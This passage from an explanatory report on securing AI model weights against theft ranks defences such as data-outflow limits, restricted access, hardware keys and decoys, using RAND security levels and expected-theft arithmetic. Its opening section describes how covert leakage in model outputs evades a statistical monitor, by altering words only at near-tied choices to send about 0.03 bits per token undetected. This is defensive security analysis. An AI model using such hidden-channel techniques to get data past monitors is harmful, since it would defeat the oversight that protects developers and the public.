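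Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested such checks on four models. An alarm based on single suspicious words flagged nearly all honest traffic and missed thieves who didn't know the random numbers. A method that added up weak evidence over many answers caught all of those thieves, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

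Thieves who knew the random numbers did better by changing a word only when two choices were almost tied, where honest servers also disagree. On one model, the new method never caught them within 250 answers while they sent about 0.03 bits per word or part of a word. At that rate, the 250 answers would carry about 2,000 bits, a tiny fraction of a terabyte but enough for several encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method can slow the theft of weights without stopping small secrets from leaking.

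Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three papers on compressing and checking answers. The company is therefore studying these methods, but the papers don't show that it uses them.

### Decoys and marked copies

A decoy is a file or account that no employee has any reason to open. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights, kept on a poorly protected server, that sets off an alarm if anyone accesses it. Decoys raise few false alarms, unlike software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour. They work best against an intruder who is searching, because an insider who uses the real weights every day won't open a fake set. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

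A company could also put a hidden mark in each copy of the weights, which wouldn't prevent a theft but could reveal where a leaked copy came from. Brown and colleagues hid a code for the time and place of storage in one layer of a model, and could still read it after training the model further. They did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

### What RAND asks for, and what companies say they have

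| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | Checks on reliability like those for people who handle American nuclear weapons | Nobody works with the weights alone |
| Changes to sensitive code | Two people approve | At least 24 hours for others to object | As at SL4 |
| Outgoing data | A cap for people who run their own programs on the weights | Hardware caps on every connection, for example 5 per cent of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network |
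| Weights in use | Interfaces that make copying hard | Chips that keep the weights encrypted | Tamper-proof devices that can't release the weights |
| Decoys | Some, unknown to most staff | Better ones, closely watched | As at SL4 |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

The levels are cumulative, and the figures are suggestions. RAND knew of no existing version of the SL5 devices in 2024.

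In the last row, RAND counts a layer as independent only if it would still protect the weights after every other layer had failed. Two passwords in the same password manager therefore count as one layer.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had two-person approval, hardware keys, decoys and preliminary limits on outgoing data, and that it required equivalent protections from companies that host its models. It did not list chips that keep weights encrypted in use, though its list was incomplete. It had Claude help with routine code reviews so that the extra reviews would not slow its engineers. Anthropic expects it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and sees the limits on outgoing data as preparation for that.

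OpenAI described some similar measures in June 2024. More than one person has to approve access to the stored weights of its sensitive research models, and its research systems can connect only to approved internet addresses. A list of approved addresses doesn't cap how much data can leave, so a thief who can use one of them can send as much as the connection allows.

According to its roadmap, Anthropic had begun two ambitious research projects, which it calls "moonshots", by 2 April 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was not protecting its own best models well enough, which suggests how far current practice is from that recommendation.

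### Which step is worth attacking?

As an invented example, suppose spies approach 200 of a company's staff in a year and compromise 2 per cent of them, or four people. If one of the four can reach the weights, and the spies get a usable copy out 20 per cent of the time, the company should expect 0.2 thefts a year, or one every five years.

| Change | Step it affects | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
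| None | | 0.2 |
| Staff keep their profiles vague | Share who can reach the weights falls from 25% to 15% | 0.12 |
| The company halves successful compromises | 2% falls to 1% | 0.1 |
| The company cuts access fivefold | 25% falls to 5% | 0.04 |
| The company limits outgoing data | Copies that get out fall from 20% to 2% | 0.02 |

The steps multiply, so a tenfold improvement at any of them would have the same effect, and the order of the table depends on how large a cut is realistic at each step. Vague profiles can't do much more, because spies have other sources. Training is unlikely to halve compromises, given the results of the phishing trials, but hardware keys might if most compromises start with a stolen login. Managers can cut access fivefold by changing permissions and giving researchers a restricted interface. The tenfold cut in copies that get out is the least certain figure, because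 it assumes both a tight cap and someone responding to the alarms.

### Where the example breaks down

The spies could try more often. With 1,000 approaches a year instead of 200, the company should expect one theft a year if it changes nothing, and 0.1 with the limit on outgoing data. The spies would need twice as many approaches to cancel out a halving of compromises, and ten times as many to cancel out the limit on outgoing data. If 5.6 per cent of recipients report an approach, as at the American university, ten times as many approaches would produce about 112 reports a year instead of 11.

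Spies who know exactly who can reach the weights would approach only those people. Cutting access from 80 people to 16 still helps, because spies would have fewer people to try and each would notice repeated approaches. If spies can safely approach each person twice a year, expected thefts fall from 0.64 to about 0.13, the same fivefold cut as before.

An insider with legitimate access skips the first three steps. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance each year of recruiting one, and that the insider gets the weights out half the time without a limit on outgoing data and a fifth of the time with it. Some insiders still succeed because they may know about exceptions or be able to carry a drive out of the building. The limit then cuts expected thefts by insiders from 0.025 to 0.01 a year, but their share of all expected thefts rises from about a tenth to a third, because the limit stops outsiders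 more effectively. Two-person approval and a ban on personal devices near the weights matter more for the thefts that remain.

The most serious problem with multiplying the steps is that they may depend on one another. Multiplying them gives 0.004 expected thefts a year after cutting access fivefold and limiting outgoing data. But suppose one compromised account in 50 belongs to an administrator who can both grant access and raise the data limit. With four compromises a year, spies would gain such an account 0.08 times a year. If they then succeeded half the time, that route alone would produce 0.04 expected thefts a year, ten times the multiplied estimate.

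A company can avoid this by giving the two powers to different people and putting the cap in hardware that no administrator can change remotely. RAND wants independent layers for the same reason.

The example also leaves out thefts that don't start with a staff member, such as a break-in through a software flaw, a supplier or a cloud company. A limit on outgoing data covers any of these routes that pass through the company's network, but cutting the number of staff with access does not. Neither measure would have stopped the contractors who used Mythos Preview for two weeks without copying it.

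### Ranking the practices

The ranking orders measures by their effect on weight theft, then by cost and evidence where the effects are similar. It is a judgement based on the trials, expert opinion and arithmetic above.

| Rank | Practice | Effect on weight theft | Cost, including burden on staff | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on outgoing data, with someone to act on alarms | Large | High for customer services, moderate elsewhere | Moderate: clear arithmetic and laboratory tests, but experts disagree |
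| 2 | Fewer people with access, through restricted interfaces | Large | Moderate, mostly for researchers | Moderate: clear arithmetic, but experts disagree about numbers |
| 3 | Hardware security keys | Moderate | Low | Strong: tests on real attacks |
| 4 | Approval by two people, with a delay | Moderate | Moderate | Weak: long use elsewhere but no measured effect |
| 5 | Chips that keep weights encrypted in use | Moderate, perhaps large | High | Weak: experts agree, but researchers have broken some versions |
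| 6 | Compartmentalisation | Moderate | High | Weak: expert opinion and a few cases |
| 7 | Easy reporting of suspicious approaches | Small to moderate | Moderate | Moderate: field trials of reporting, not of theft |
| 8 | Vetting and monitoring of staff | Small to moderate | High, with harm to innocent people | Weak: it catches some impostors and misses most who turn later |
| 9 | Decoy files | Small | Low | Weak: experts disagree |
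| 10 | Vaguer profiles and job advertisements | Small | Low | Weak: arithmetic only |
| 11 | Annual phishing training | Very small | Moderate | Strong: large trials found little or no benefit |
| 12 | Review of papers and talks | Almost none | High | Weak: expert opinion |

The evidence for hardware keys is much better than for the two measures ranked above them, so a company that wanted proof before spending money would start with them. They rank third because they close only one way in, whereas the first two measures still work after an intruder has found another. Encrypted chips would rank higher if manufacturers made them resistant to physical attack, because they could then also protect weights from a cloud company's staff.

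For algorithmic insights, compartmentalisation would rank first, limits on outgoing data would fall almost to the bottom, and reviewing papers would have some value.
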